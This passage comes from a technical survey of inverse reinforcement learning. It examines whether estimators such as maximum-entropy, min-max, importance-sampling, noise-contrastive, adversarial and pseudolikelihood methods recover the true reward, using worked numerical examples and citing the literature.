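| The expert (θ* = ln 3) | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Trajectory-level model, θ = ln 3 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| Trajectory-level model, θ = 0.294 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.208 |

At the true parameter, the trajectory-level model predicts that the expert wins 90% of gambles. This is far too many wins, so the fit lowers θ until the predicted number of wins is right. The fitted model still predicts that the expert wins 64% of gambles, but offsets this by predicting that the expert gambles less often.

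The error grows as the expert values the prize more. An expert with a very large θ* gambles almost every time and wins half the time, so the observed average is close to 1. The equation then gives e^(2θ) = 3, or θ ≈ 0.549, which is the highest limit any expert in this example can produce.

The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper has a different limit. It computes the action probabilities from trajectory-level weights, but uses the true transition probabilities to predict how often each state occurs. In the gamble, its model average is (1 + e^(2θ)) / (3 + e^(2θ)). Setting this to 0.75 gives e^(2θ) = 5, or θ ≈ 0.805, which is closer to the true value, but the estimator is still inconsistent. The exact average over outcomes that Ziebart and colleagues began with isn't the soft-optimal model either, because in it the agent chooses as if it had already seen the coin. At θ = ln 3, that agent gambles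 with probability 0.9 when it would win and 0.5 when it would lose, which averages to 0.70.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) justifies the trajectory-level model on the grounds that, among all distributions over trajectories that match the observed features, it has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that the environment's dynamics alone would give. This also holds in the gamble, but there the closest distribution changes the coin's odds as well as the expert's choices, and no policy can win 64% of the time with a fair coin. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes more generally that a maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

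The formula is still in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a version of it for stochastic environments, and *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the transition probabilities in its Z. How much this matters depends on how random the environment is. If the gamble won 99% of the time and gave a reward of θ/0.99, so that it was still worth θ on average, the trajectory-level estimate would converge to 1.068, which might be acceptable for a robot arm with slightly noisy motors.

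### Keeping the coin fair

The 2010 paper avoids the problem by treating the transition distribution as given and choosing only the policy. It maximises causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows at the time. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment, and Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. In the gamble, the coin toss would add log 2 to the entropy, so an agent that didn't care about the prize would gamble with probability 2/3.

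Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the causal model minimises the worst-case log-loss when predicting actions one at a time, given the dynamics and the expert's average features. They say the earlier approach lacks this guarantee.

Maximising causal entropy subject to matching the expert's features leads to min-max IRL, with the loss J(θ) − θ·φ̄. The function J, the highest expected reward plus entropy, takes the place of log Z. Its gradient is the expected feature total of the soft-optimal policy under the true transitions. In the gamble, J(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), so the equation becomes

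e^θ / (1 + e^θ) = φ̄

Since φ̄ converges to 0.75, the estimate converges to ln 3.

Maximum-likelihood IRL has the same limit, but in a finite sample the two estimates can differ. Suppose the expert gambles in 75 of 100 trajectories and wins 40 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on how often the expert gambles, so it is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The min-max estimate depends on the average feature, which is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, so it is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A fair coin would give 37.5 wins on average, and the extra wins raise the min-max estimate even though they reflect luck rather than the expert's preferences. With more trajectories, the share of wins converges to its expected value and the difference disappears.

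### Why the two methods agree in the limit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result. With unlimited data, maximum-likelihood and min-max IRL are equivalent for any class of bounded rewards, and with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state they are equivalent on every sample. The proof starts from the log-probability of an action when transitions are random:

log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)] − Vₜ(sₜ)

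The values no longer cancel along the trajectory, because the expectation is over all possible next states and the trajectory contains only one of them. We can measure the difference with a term for the luck of each transition:

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

It is positive when the expert lands in a better state than expected. Replacing the expectation with Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − δₜ and adding up over the trajectory gives

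−Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = [J(θ) − R(τ; θ)] + [V₀(s₀) − J(θ)] + Σₜ δₜ

The left side is the maximum-likelihood loss for one trajectory, and the first bracket is the min-max loss. The second bracket is the difference between V₀(s₀) and its average, J(θ), which arises because the starting state is random.

Each luck term has mean zero at every θ, because the environment draws the next state from T after the expert has chosen an action. The two expected losses are therefore equal at every θ and have the same minimisers. This holds even if the expert isn't soft-optimal, as long as the analyst has the right transition distribution. If the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, the luck terms are zero and the two losses are equal on every sample.

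In the gamble, δ is θ after a win and −θ after a loss. With 40 wins and 35 losses in 100 trajectories, the average luck term is 0.05θ. Adding this to the min-max loss, log(1 + e^θ) − 0.80θ, gives log(1 + e^θ) − 0.75θ, which is the maximum-likelihood loss.

Gleave and Toyer derive the same equivalence from the expected log-likelihood and warn that it may not hold exactly in a finite sample. The decomposition shows how large the discrepancy is.

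Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a converse, which starts from any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities and uses log π(a | s) as the reward. The value function is then zero everywhere, so luck in the transitions has no effect. Min-max IRL over these rewards therefore gives the same answer as fitting the policies directly, on every sample and with any transitions. This makes behaviour cloning a special case of min-max IRL, in which leaving out the normalisers changes nothing because they all equal 1.

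### Why one loss is convex and the other may not be

The min-max loss is convex in θ when the reward is linear in θ. For a fixed policy, the expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of θ plus a constant. J is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex, and subtracting the linear term θ·φ̄ preserves convexity.

The maximum-likelihood loss adds the luck terms δₜ. Each Vₜ is convex in θ for the same reason as J, but δₜ is the difference between two convex functions, so it can curve upward or downward. In a sample, the value of each possible next state is weighted by its observed frequency minus its true probability. States that came up less often than expected get negative weights, which make their weighted terms concave. This causes no trouble in the gamble, because no choices remain after the coin toss and the values are linear in θ.

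Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a small example in which it does cause a problem. The expert starts in state x and makes two choices between actions a and b. The first choice gives no reward, but it determines the next state: action a leads to y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second choice, action a gives a reward of θₓ in state x or θᵧ in state y, and action b gives 0. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the expert takes b, lands in y and then takes a.

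We can compute the loss at two parameter values and at the point halfway between them:

| (θₓ, θᵧ) | Min-max loss | Luck term | Maximum-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The maximum-likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it isn't convex. The min-max loss is lower at the midpoint, which is consistent with convexity. The luck term here is half the difference between the values of y and x, and it is largest at the midpoint.

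Ziebart and colleagues noted in a footnote to their 2008 paper that removing the environment's randomness from the observed features would make better use of finite data, but that the resulting log-likelihood is non-convex.

The example has only one trajectory, and the problem fades as data accumulate. In a finite process with linear, identifiable rewards, the observed transition frequencies converge to the true probabilities, so the second derivatives of the luck terms go to zero uniformly on any bounded set of θ. Because the min-max loss has strictly positive curvature in every direction, the average maximum-likelihood loss is also eventually convex on that set with probability 1. This may take a very large sample if an important random transition is rare. With few trajectories, an analyst may reasonably prefer min-max IRL because its minimum is easier to find, even though its estimate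 is noisier when chance outcomes affect the features.

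## Which ways of avoiding the exact calculation keep the estimator consistent?

In a large problem, an analyst can't sum over every trajectory to get Z, or solve the soft recursion again for every candidate θ. Sampling, a classifier or a regression can replace these calculations. Each substitute changes the score equation, so we need to check whether the root of the new equation still converges to θ*.

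### Estimating Z from sampled trajectories

Importance sampling estimates Z from K trajectories drawn from a distribution q that the analyst chooses:

Ẑ(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ exp(R(τₖ; θ)) / q(τₖ)

Dividing by q corrects for q producing some trajectories more often than others. If q gives every possible trajectory positive probability, the expected value of Ẑ equals Z.

The likelihood contains log Z, though, and log Ẑ is biased even when Ẑ isn't. The logarithm is concave, so log Ẑ is too low on average:

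E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − ρ/(2K)

Here ρ is the variance of a single term in the sum, divided by Z². A bias that was the same at every θ would not move the maximum, but ρ usually depends on θ.

Take the two-action example with θ* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and let q choose each action with probability 1/2. Then ρ = ((e^θ − 1)/(e^θ + 1))², which grows as θ moves away from zero. Large values of θ therefore look better than they should. If the analyst makes K new draws for each demonstration, the estimate has the following limit as the number of demonstrations grows:

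| Draws per demonstration, K | Limit of θ̂ |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none (the likelihood keeps rising) |
| 3 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 1.11 |

More demonstrations don't remove this error, but more draws do. For large K the error is about 1/K in this example.

When all demonstrations have the same starting state, there is only one Z to estimate, and it is natural to use one set of K draws for all of them. The error then takes a different form. If k of the K draws are action 1, the estimate is

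θ̂ = ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) − ln(k / (K − k))

If 55 of 100 draws are action 1, the second term shifts the estimate by −0.20, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The shift is random, with a standard deviation of about 2/√K for K draws.

In both cases, consistency requires K to go to infinity along with n. Econometricians have studied how fast K should grow in work on simulated maximum likelihood. *The Asymptotic Distribution of Estimators with Overlapping Simulation Draws* (Armstrong, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) compares the two designs. With separate draws for each observation, K must grow faster than √n for the usual large-sample normal distribution to hold, because the bias of order 1/K then becomes small next to the sampling error of order 1/√n. With shared draws, any K that goes to infinity is enough for a normal distribution, but the error shrinks only at the rate 1/√min(n, K).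 So 10,000 demonstrations with 100 shared draws give roughly the precision of 100 demonstrations. The theorems assume an unbiased simulation of the likelihood itself, whereas here the simulated quantity is in the denominator. The growth rates carry over because the expansion of the logarithm is the same apart from its sign.

### Which trajectories to sample

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses importance sampling because it doesn't require the transition distribution. In the paper's model, the probability of a trajectory is its probability under a baseline policy multiplied by exp(R(τ; θ))/Z. The transition probabilities appear in both the model and the sampling distribution, so they cancel, leaving the ratio of the baseline policy's action probabilities to the sampling policy's. The analyst only needs to be able to run the sampling policy.

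The estimate depends on the baseline policy. If the baseline chooses action 1 with probability 0.6 in the two-action example, the estimate converges to ln 3 − ln 1.5 ≈ 0.69. The fitted reward captures only how the expert differs from the baseline, so matching the soft-optimal model requires a uniform baseline. When outcomes are random, using the trajectory-level model with a single Z causes another error, which more draws cannot remove. In the gamble from the previous section, the estimate converges to 0.294 instead of 1.099.

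Boularias and colleagues nevertheless report good policies in environments with random outcomes. On a simulated racetrack where accelerating at high speed worked only 20% of the time, ten demonstrations were enough for nearly optimal driving. This result is evidence about behaviour, which can be nearly optimal even when the reward weights are wrong.

The number of draws needed depends heavily on q. Suppose the expert makes 50 independent choices like the one in the two-action example, and q still chooses at random. Then ρ = 1.25⁵⁰ − 1, or about 70,000, because almost none of the random trajectories resemble the ones that contribute most to Z. If q were proportional to exp(R(τ; θ)), every term in the sum would equal Z and a single draw would be enough. But that q is the soft-optimal policy for the current θ, and finding it requires the calculation the analyst wanted to avoid.

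In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) alternate between updating the reward with the current samples and gradually improving the sampling policy for the current reward. They keep old samples, and when estimating Z they divide each sample's term by the sample's average density under all the policies used for sampling. They used this algorithm to train neural-network rewards for a robot that learned to place dishes in a rack.

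They also show that leaving out the division by q, as some earlier methods did, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent. In the two-action example, if the sampling policy has learned to copy the expert, it chooses action 1 with probability 0.75, and the unweighted average converges to 0.75e^θ + 0.25. The resulting score equation has its root at θ = 0, so the analyst would conclude that the expert has no preference.

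Finn and colleagues found that the objective often became unbounded with small batches. In the two-action example, this happens when none of the draws is action 1, because Ẑ then doesn't depend on θ and nothing penalises raising θ. To prevent this, they add the demonstrations to the samples. This requires the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so they fit a Gaussian to them. A poor fit can make the estimator inconsistent again. Suppose half the samples are demonstrations, half are uniform draws, and the analyst wrongly treats the demonstrations as uniform too. The estimate then converges to ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

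### Making log Z a parameter

It would be simpler to treat log Z as one more unknown number c and estimate it together with θ. Maximum likelihood can't do this, since lowering c raises R(τ; θ) − c for every demonstration without limit. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, makes it possible by turning the problem into classification. The analyst mixes the n demonstrations with K "noise" trajectories from a known distribution q and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The log-odds that a trajectory is a demonstration must have the form

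R(τ; θ) − c − log q(τ) + log(n/K)

and the analyst maximises the classifier's likelihood over θ and c together. If c is too low, the classifier mistakes noise for demonstrations, so its likelihood has a maximum.

The method is consistent because, at the true parameters, its formula gives the log-odds of the best possible classifier, log p(τ; θ*) − log q(τ) + log(n/K). The formula equals these log-odds when R(τ; θ) − c = R(τ; θ*) − log Z(θ*) for every trajectory. This holds at θ = θ* and c = log Z(θ*), and for no other pair if θ is identifiable. For linear rewards, the method is ordinary logistic regression on the feature totals, with −log q(τ) + log(n/K) as a known offset.

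Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018), in *Noise contrastive estimation*, give precise conditions:

- the model is correct and identifiable;
- the noise has positive probability wherever the model does;
- exp(R) is continuous in θ, and an integrability condition like the one in Wald's theorem holds (automatically, if rewards are linear);
- the estimates stay in a compact set;
- K grows in proportion to n.

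The estimates of θ and c then converge to their true values with probability 1. The noise trajectories don't have to be independent, so they can come from a Markov chain simulation. The same theorem covers importance sampling with shared draws.

The coverage condition is easy to violate. If some demonstrations include hard braking but the noise never does, the hard-braking feature perfectly separates those demonstrations from the noise, and its estimated weight is infinite.

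In the two-action example with uniform noise, the classifier gives the same θ̂ as importance sampling with shared draws, so it has the same permanent error when K is fixed. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) also points out that the fitted c needn't equal log Z(θ̂) in a finite sample. For example, if action 1 makes up 76% of demonstrations and 52% of noise, then θ̂ ≈ 1.073 and ĉ ≈ 1.386, while log Z(θ̂) ≈ 1.367. The gap goes to zero as the demonstration and noise samples both grow.

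The two methods differ in larger problems. Riou-Durand and Chopin prove that with independent noise and K proportional to n, noise-contrastive estimation never has a larger asymptotic variance than importance sampling. In their simulations, the advantage was greatest when there was little noise data or q matched the demonstrations poorly. If q equals the distribution of the demonstrations, both methods have 1 + n/K times the variance of exact maximum likelihood.

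None of this corrects a wrong model. With random transitions, a classifier of whole trajectories with a single c fits the trajectory-level model, and in the gamble it also converges to 0.294. The soft-optimal model has a normaliser for each state, so fitting it would require c to be a function of the state. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) describes an alternative, analysed by Ma and Collins in 2018, in which the classifier ranks the observed outcome against several noise outcomes for the same condition. All the candidates share the same normaliser, so it cancels. For IRL, this would mean ranking the expert's action against other actions in the same state. However, the scores in that ranking are the values Q(s, a; θ), not the rewards, so computing them still requires solving the planning problem.

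### Adversarial IRL

The noise in noise-contrastive estimation can come from a policy that improves during training. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, show that this gives guided cost learning in another form. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. If the generator is a policy with known density q, and the discriminator has the form

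D(τ) = (exp(R(τ; θ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ; θ))/Z + q(τ))

then log Z enters the discriminator's log-odds as a constant, like c above. The best Z for a given reward is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, in which the current model supplies the missing density of the demonstrations. Because q appears explicitly in D, the best reward doesn't depend on which q the analyst uses. The policy therefore doesn't have to be optimal for the estimate to be consistent. Improving it only reduces the variance.

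Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a direct implementation performed very poorly, because weights for entire trajectories vary so much. Their method, AIRL, classifies single steps:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

Each round collects trajectories from the current policy π, trains D to separate them from the expert's, and improves π using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

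There is no Z in this formula, but the policy now has to converge. With unlimited data and a flexible f, the best discriminator satisfies

exp(f) = π_E(a | s) × d_E(s) / d_π(s)

where π_E is the expert's policy, and d_E(s) and d_π(s) are the shares of time that the expert and the current policy spend in state s. If the current policy visits a state twice as often as the expert does, f is too low by log 2 ≈ 0.69 there. The error disappears only when the policy visits states as often as the expert. At that point f = log π_E, the member of the shaping class with zero value in every state, so an unrestricted f gives the analyst no more than behaviour cloning would.

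To get a reward that might transfer, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward estimate and h absorbs shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals the value function up to a constant, under these assumptions:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- transitions are deterministic;
- links between states that can follow the same state connect all the states;
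- training has reached the optimal f.

The proof equates f with the expert's log-policy, which for such a reward is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Moving everything that depends on s to one side leaves γ(V(s′) − h(s′)) on the other. This term must therefore be the same for every state s′ that can follow s, and the links between states then make it the same for all states.

The theorem assumes that f is optimal and doesn't give conditions under which training on a finite sample brings f close to the optimum. A consistency proof would also need function families for g and h that contain the true functions, a policy that converges to the expert's, and a discriminator that reaches its global optimum.

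Random transitions cause a more basic difficulty. The expert and the policy face the same transition probabilities, so the best f depends only on s and a. But h(s′) varies with the next state, so the restricted form usually can't represent the best f. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of log π_E, but f can be such an estimate without having the right optimum.

They also state a theorem about transfer, under which a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy in one environment will do so in all of them. The theorem requires the links but not deterministic transitions. All states are linked in the earlier counterexample where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, so the theorem should hold there, but it fails. The correct condition for random transitions is the one from the identifiability results, which concerns expected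 next values instead of possible next states.

### Solving the planning problem exactly, or once

The methods so far avoid summing over trajectories. Econometricians concentrated instead on the computation needed to solve the soft recursion again for each θ. Rust's 1987 study of bus engines used the two nested loops described earlier, known as the nested fixed point algorithm. Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement. Rust first estimated how mileage increases from month to month, and then chose the cost parameters that maximised the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions.

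This is exact maximum likelihood, so it is consistent under the earlier theorems as long as the inner loop gets close enough to the solution. If the loop always stops early, it leaves an error that more data won't remove. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error in Q by a factor of a million can take about 1,375 passes.

Hotz and Miller (1993) avoid the repeated solutions by estimating the policy first. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, describe the two steps and the later refinements. The first step estimates the choice probabilities π̂(a | s) from the data, for example with observed proportions. Given π̂, the value function solves

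V(s) = Σₐ π̂(a | s) [r(s, a; θ) − log π̂(a | s) + γ E[V(s′)]]

which is linear in V, so there is no log-sum-exp to iterate. If rewards are linear too, the solution has the form

Q(s, a) = θ·F(s, a) + e(s, a)

F is the expected discounted feature total after taking action a and then following π̂, and e is the expected discounted entropy. The analyst computes F and e once. In the second step, the analyst fits θ by maximising the likelihood of the observed actions, with action probabilities proportional to exp(θ·F + e), which is a logistic regression.

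As n grows, π̂ converges to the true policy. The formula for Q is then exact at θ*, so the second step has its maximum there in the limit. The maximum is unique under the same identifiability condition as before, because F minus its average over actions is the vector A from the score equation. The two-step estimator is therefore consistent if the analyst estimates the choice probabilities and transitions consistently. Zeng, Hong and Garcia warn that in high-dimensional problems the first-step estimates are likely to be poor and the reward estimates can have a substantial finite-sample bias.

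Small errors in π̂ have little effect on the computed value, because the true policy maximises reward plus entropy, so a small deviation from it has no first-order effect. In the earlier example of stopping or moving on, the expert takes the better action at the second choice with probability 0.731, and the value of moving on is 1.313. If the first step estimates that probability as 0.6, the formula gives a value of 1.273, which is too low by 0.040. Halving the error in the probability reduces the error in the value to 0.010.

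Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the two steps, each time replacing π̂ with the choice probabilities implied by the latest fitted θ. For a single agent, the property just described means that each round turns a small error in the probabilities into a much smaller one. If the iteration converges, the new probabilities equal the old ones, so Q is exact and θ is a root of the exact score equation, found without an inner loop.

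### When iteration leads away from the truth

In a game, one player's choice probabilities directly affect another player's payoffs, so errors in those probabilities have a first-order effect. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler showed in 2010 that the iterated estimator can therefore converge to the wrong value, even when the two-step estimator is consistent.

The mechanism appears in a small game where two firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. A firm that enters receives a private random amount, uniform between 0 and 1, plus θ if its rival also enters. If the rival enters with probability P, the firm enters with probability 1 + θP, provided this is between 0 and 1. Let θ* = −2, and suppose both firms enter with probability 1/3, which is an equilibrium because 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

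The two-step estimator puts the observed entry shares into the formula, and its estimate converges to −2. Suppose the analyst iterates instead, and sampling error makes firm 1's starting probability 1% higher than firm 2's. Firm 2 then seems to face a rival more likely to enter, so its fitted probability falls, while firm 1's rises. Each early round roughly doubles the gap. The iteration settles with entry probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21 and an estimate of −1. These values agree with each other, since 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 and 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, but neither probability is close to the observed share of 1/3.

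A larger sample shrinks the starting gap but almost never makes it exactly zero, so the iteration still moves away, only a few rounds later. The estimator is still consistent here if the analyst fixes the number of rounds in advance, because the starting error shrinks with n and a fixed number of rounds can multiply it only by a bounded amount. It is not consistent if the analyst runs the iteration until it converges.

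### Learning the transitions

In a finite process, a consistent estimate of T is enough for methods that plan, but the analyst may have few recordings of some actions. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) first fit a transition model to a separate data set, then estimate the reward by maximum likelihood under that model. They lower the reward of state-action pairs where the fitted model is uncertain, so that the planned policy avoids pairs where the model may be badly wrong.

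Their objective is the min-max objective with an estimated T and the added penalty. They prove that it differs from the log-likelihood by at most a constant times the transition model's error, averaged over the state-action pairs the expert visits. The transition data therefore don't have to cover the whole environment. For finite processes, the required number of transitions grows with the number of expert-visited pairs times the number of expert-visited states, divided by the square of the desired accuracy.

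The estimate's expected log-likelihood is guaranteed to come within ε of the penalised model's maximum, but the reward that attains this maximum need not be the one that generated the data. If the penalty lowers the reward of action 1 by 0.5 in the two-action example, the estimate converges to ln 3 + 0.5 ≈ 1.60, because the fitted reward has to cancel the penalty. The estimator is consistent only if the penalty goes to zero as the transition data accumulate and the reward is identifiable.

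Maximum-likelihood and min-max IRL give the same estimate if the task has a fixed last step and the analyst estimates T separately for each step, using the observed frequencies in the demonstrations. The luck terms from the previous section then add up to exactly zero, because the average outcome in the sample is the expected outcome under the fitted model. With linear rewards, the log-likelihood is also concave, so it has no bad local maxima. In the example with 75 gambles and 40 wins, the two methods gave 1.099 and 1.386 when the analyst knew that the coin was fair. With an estimated winning probability of 40/75, both give 1.030, although this estimate is still subject to luck.

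### Classification followed by regression

If the analyst doesn't want to assume a parametric reward, a normalisation can take its place. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proposes an algorithm called GenPQR for this case. It uses the kind of constraint described earlier, which fixes the average reward under a reference policy μ in each state, here at a chosen value g(s). The algorithm has three steps:

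1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, û(s, a).
2. Find the Q that solves Q(s, a) = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ E[Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)], where the sum is over a′.
3. Return r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The second step requires no model of the transitions. The analyst starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition using the recorded next state, and fits a regression to the results. The fitted function becomes the new Q, and the process repeats.

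The loan example provides a check, with staying as the reference action and g = 0. In both states, the expert stays with probability 0.25 and switches with probability 0.75. The equation gives Q = ln 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ −13.86 for staying and ln 0.75 − 0.9 × 13.86 ≈ −12.76 for switching. The difference is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the true θ₁. As before, the normalisation forces the weight on the loan to zero.

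The paper bounds the mean squared error of r̂ over the situations in the data, and the terms of the bound give the conditions for consistency. The classifier must converge to the expert's policy, and the choice probabilities must stay above some positive number, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. The number of regressions must grow with the sample size n, but growth proportional to log n is enough. The data must cover the actions that μ takes and the states it leads to. The family of regression functions must be able to represent the target of every regression, at least in the limit, or an approximation error will remain however large n is.

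The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from transitions in which the expert took the reference action. Both started from the same AIRL policy estimate. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. As the number of actions rose to 40, leaving fewer examples of the reference action, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

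These calculations used AIRL's policy but not its reward estimate. An analyst can therefore imitate the expert with an adversarial method, without accepting the method's assumption that the reward depends only on the state, and then recover an action-dependent reward under a normalisation that suits the problem.

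## What do the published consistency theorems for games prove?

Adversarial IRL was introduced without a proof of consistency, but three papers that extend IRL to games offer one. Each claims that an equation similar to the score equation has a root that equals or converges to the true reward parameter. None of the proofs shows that solving the equation will recover the reward. The theorem for games with a few players is correct under extra conditions. One of the two theorems for very large populations is true only in the limit of infinite data, and the other fails in the two-action example.

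### Players who take turns

In a game, each agent has its own reward, which can depend on what the others do. No policy is best regardless of how the others act, so the analyst needs an equilibrium concept, which is a model of how all the rewards together produce a joint distribution of actions.

Yu and colleagues wanted one in which players sometimes make mistakes, as they do under the soft-optimal policy. In their model of a one-step game, the players keep revising their actions. At each turn, player j looks at the others' current actions a₋ⱼ and picks its own with probability

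πⱼ(aⱼ | a₋ⱼ; θⱼ) = exp(rⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; θⱼ)) / Σ exp(rⱼ(a′, a₋ⱼ; θⱼ))

where the sum is over player j's possible actions a′. After many rounds the joint distribution of actions settles down, and the equilibrium is this stationary distribution. For longer games, they work backwards from the last step with Q in place of r.

The stationary distribution usually has no explicit formula, so the analyst can't write down the likelihood. Yu and colleagues instead use a pseudolikelihood, which they credit to Besag (1975). It multiplies the probabilities of each player's action given the others' actions, so the only normalisers are the sums in the formula above. With ten players and five actions each, a joint normaliser would have 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) terms, while the pseudolikelihood needs ten sums of five terms. The reduction is smaller in longer games, because Q at an early step contains an expectation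 over everyone's later actions, which requires the joint distribution.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that the n trajectories are independent draws from this equilibrium and that each πⱼ is differentiable in θⱼ. They then claim that, with probability tending to 1, the derivative of the log-pseudolikelihood has a root that tends to the maximiser of the joint likelihood.

The proof covers one-step games and leaves longer ones to an induction. It shows that, as n grows, the average derivative converges to

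Σⱼ E[ Σ (p(aⱼ | a₋ⱼ) − πⱼ(aⱼ | a₋ⱼ; θⱼ)) ∇rⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; θⱼ) ]

Here p is the equilibrium distribution at θ*, the inner sum is over player j's actions, and the expectation is over the other players' actions. The proof treats p(aⱼ | a₋ⱼ) and πⱼ as equal at θ*, so the expression is zero there.

This shows that θ* is a root of the limiting equation, but not that the equation for a finite sample has a root nearby. The classical root theorem proves the second from the first by assuming that θ* is identifiable and lies in the interior of the parameter space, and Theorem 2 assumes neither. With only one player, the pseudolikelihood is the ordinary likelihood, so the earlier example with θ* on the boundary is a counterexample.

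Identifiability is also harder to achieve in a game. If we add any function of the others' actions to player j's reward, every term in the formula for πⱼ is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. For example, a driver may prefer that other people leave their cars at home, but we can't infer this from the driver's own choices in a one-step game. A reward family with a weight on a feature that depends only on the others' actions therefore fails the identifiability condition.

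Both gaps are easy to fill. If p(aⱼ | a₋ⱼ) equals πⱼ at θ*, the expected log-pseudolikelihood is highest there because, as with the likelihood, its shortfall at any other θ is a sum of KL divergences. The proof for finite decision processes then carries over, provided that θ* is an interior point and no other nearby θ gives the same πⱼ for every player.

### When the players' rules don't fit together

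The assumption that p(aⱼ | a₋ⱼ) equals πⱼ is more troublesome. The rule πⱼ describes how player j responds when its turn comes, but other players then respond to player j, and the data record the actions after everyone has moved. The distribution of player j's action given the others' actions in the data may therefore be quite different from πⱼ.

Yu and colleagues note that the two agree if all players have the same reward. The revision process is then a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a joint distribution by updating one variable at a time. More generally, the two agree if and only if the game is a potential game, meaning that each player's reward is the sum of a function of all the actions that is the same for every player and some function of the other players' actions.

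A small matching game shows what can happen otherwise. Two players each choose A or B. If the choices match, player 1 gains θ₁ and player 2 loses θ₂. The true values are θ₁ = θ₂ = 1.

On its turn, player 1 matches player 2 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. Player 2 then moves and matches player 1 with probability 0.269. If we record the actions after each full round, they match 26.9% of the time. The pseudolikelihood treats this as the rate at which player 1 chooses to match, so the estimate of θ₁ tends to ln(0.269/0.731) = −1, and the analyst would conclude that player 1 dislikes matching.

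| Order of moves | Share of matches | Limit of θ̂₁ | Limit of θ̂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, then player 2 | 0.269 | −1 | 1 |
| Player 2, then player 1 | 0.731 | 1 | −1 |
| Both at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is for players who move simultaneously, each responding to the others' previous actions. The paper's text describes players moving in turn, but its formula makes every player respond to the previous round.

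If both players were instead rewarded for matching, with a weight of 1, the share of matches after either player's turn would be 0.731 and both estimates would tend to 1.

When player 2 moves last in the matching game, the share of matches depends only on θ₂, so no method could recover θ₁ from these data. A fairer test of the pseudolikelihood also gives player 2 a known bonus of 1 for choosing A. Player 1 then chooses A more often the more it wants to match, so the joint distribution determines θ₁, and exact maximum likelihood is consistent. With player 2 still moving last, player 1 chooses A about 57.5% of the time and the choices match 33.8% of the time, so the pseudolikelihood estimate of θ₁ tends to ln(0.338/0.662) ≈ −0.67. This game satisfies all the stated hypotheses of Theorem 2, but the theorem's conclusion is false for it.

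Yu and colleagues know that the rules may be incompatible. They cite work on dependency networks (models that fit a separate conditional distribution for each variable) which found that the stationary distribution is nearly consistent with rules learned from a large data set. Those rules are estimated from samples of a single joint distribution, so with more data they approach its true conditionals, which are compatible with each other. In a game, the rules come from the players' rewards, so more data don't make them more compatible. In the matching game, player 1's rule gives 0.731 and the data give 0.269, however many rounds we record.

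### Correlation with the true reward

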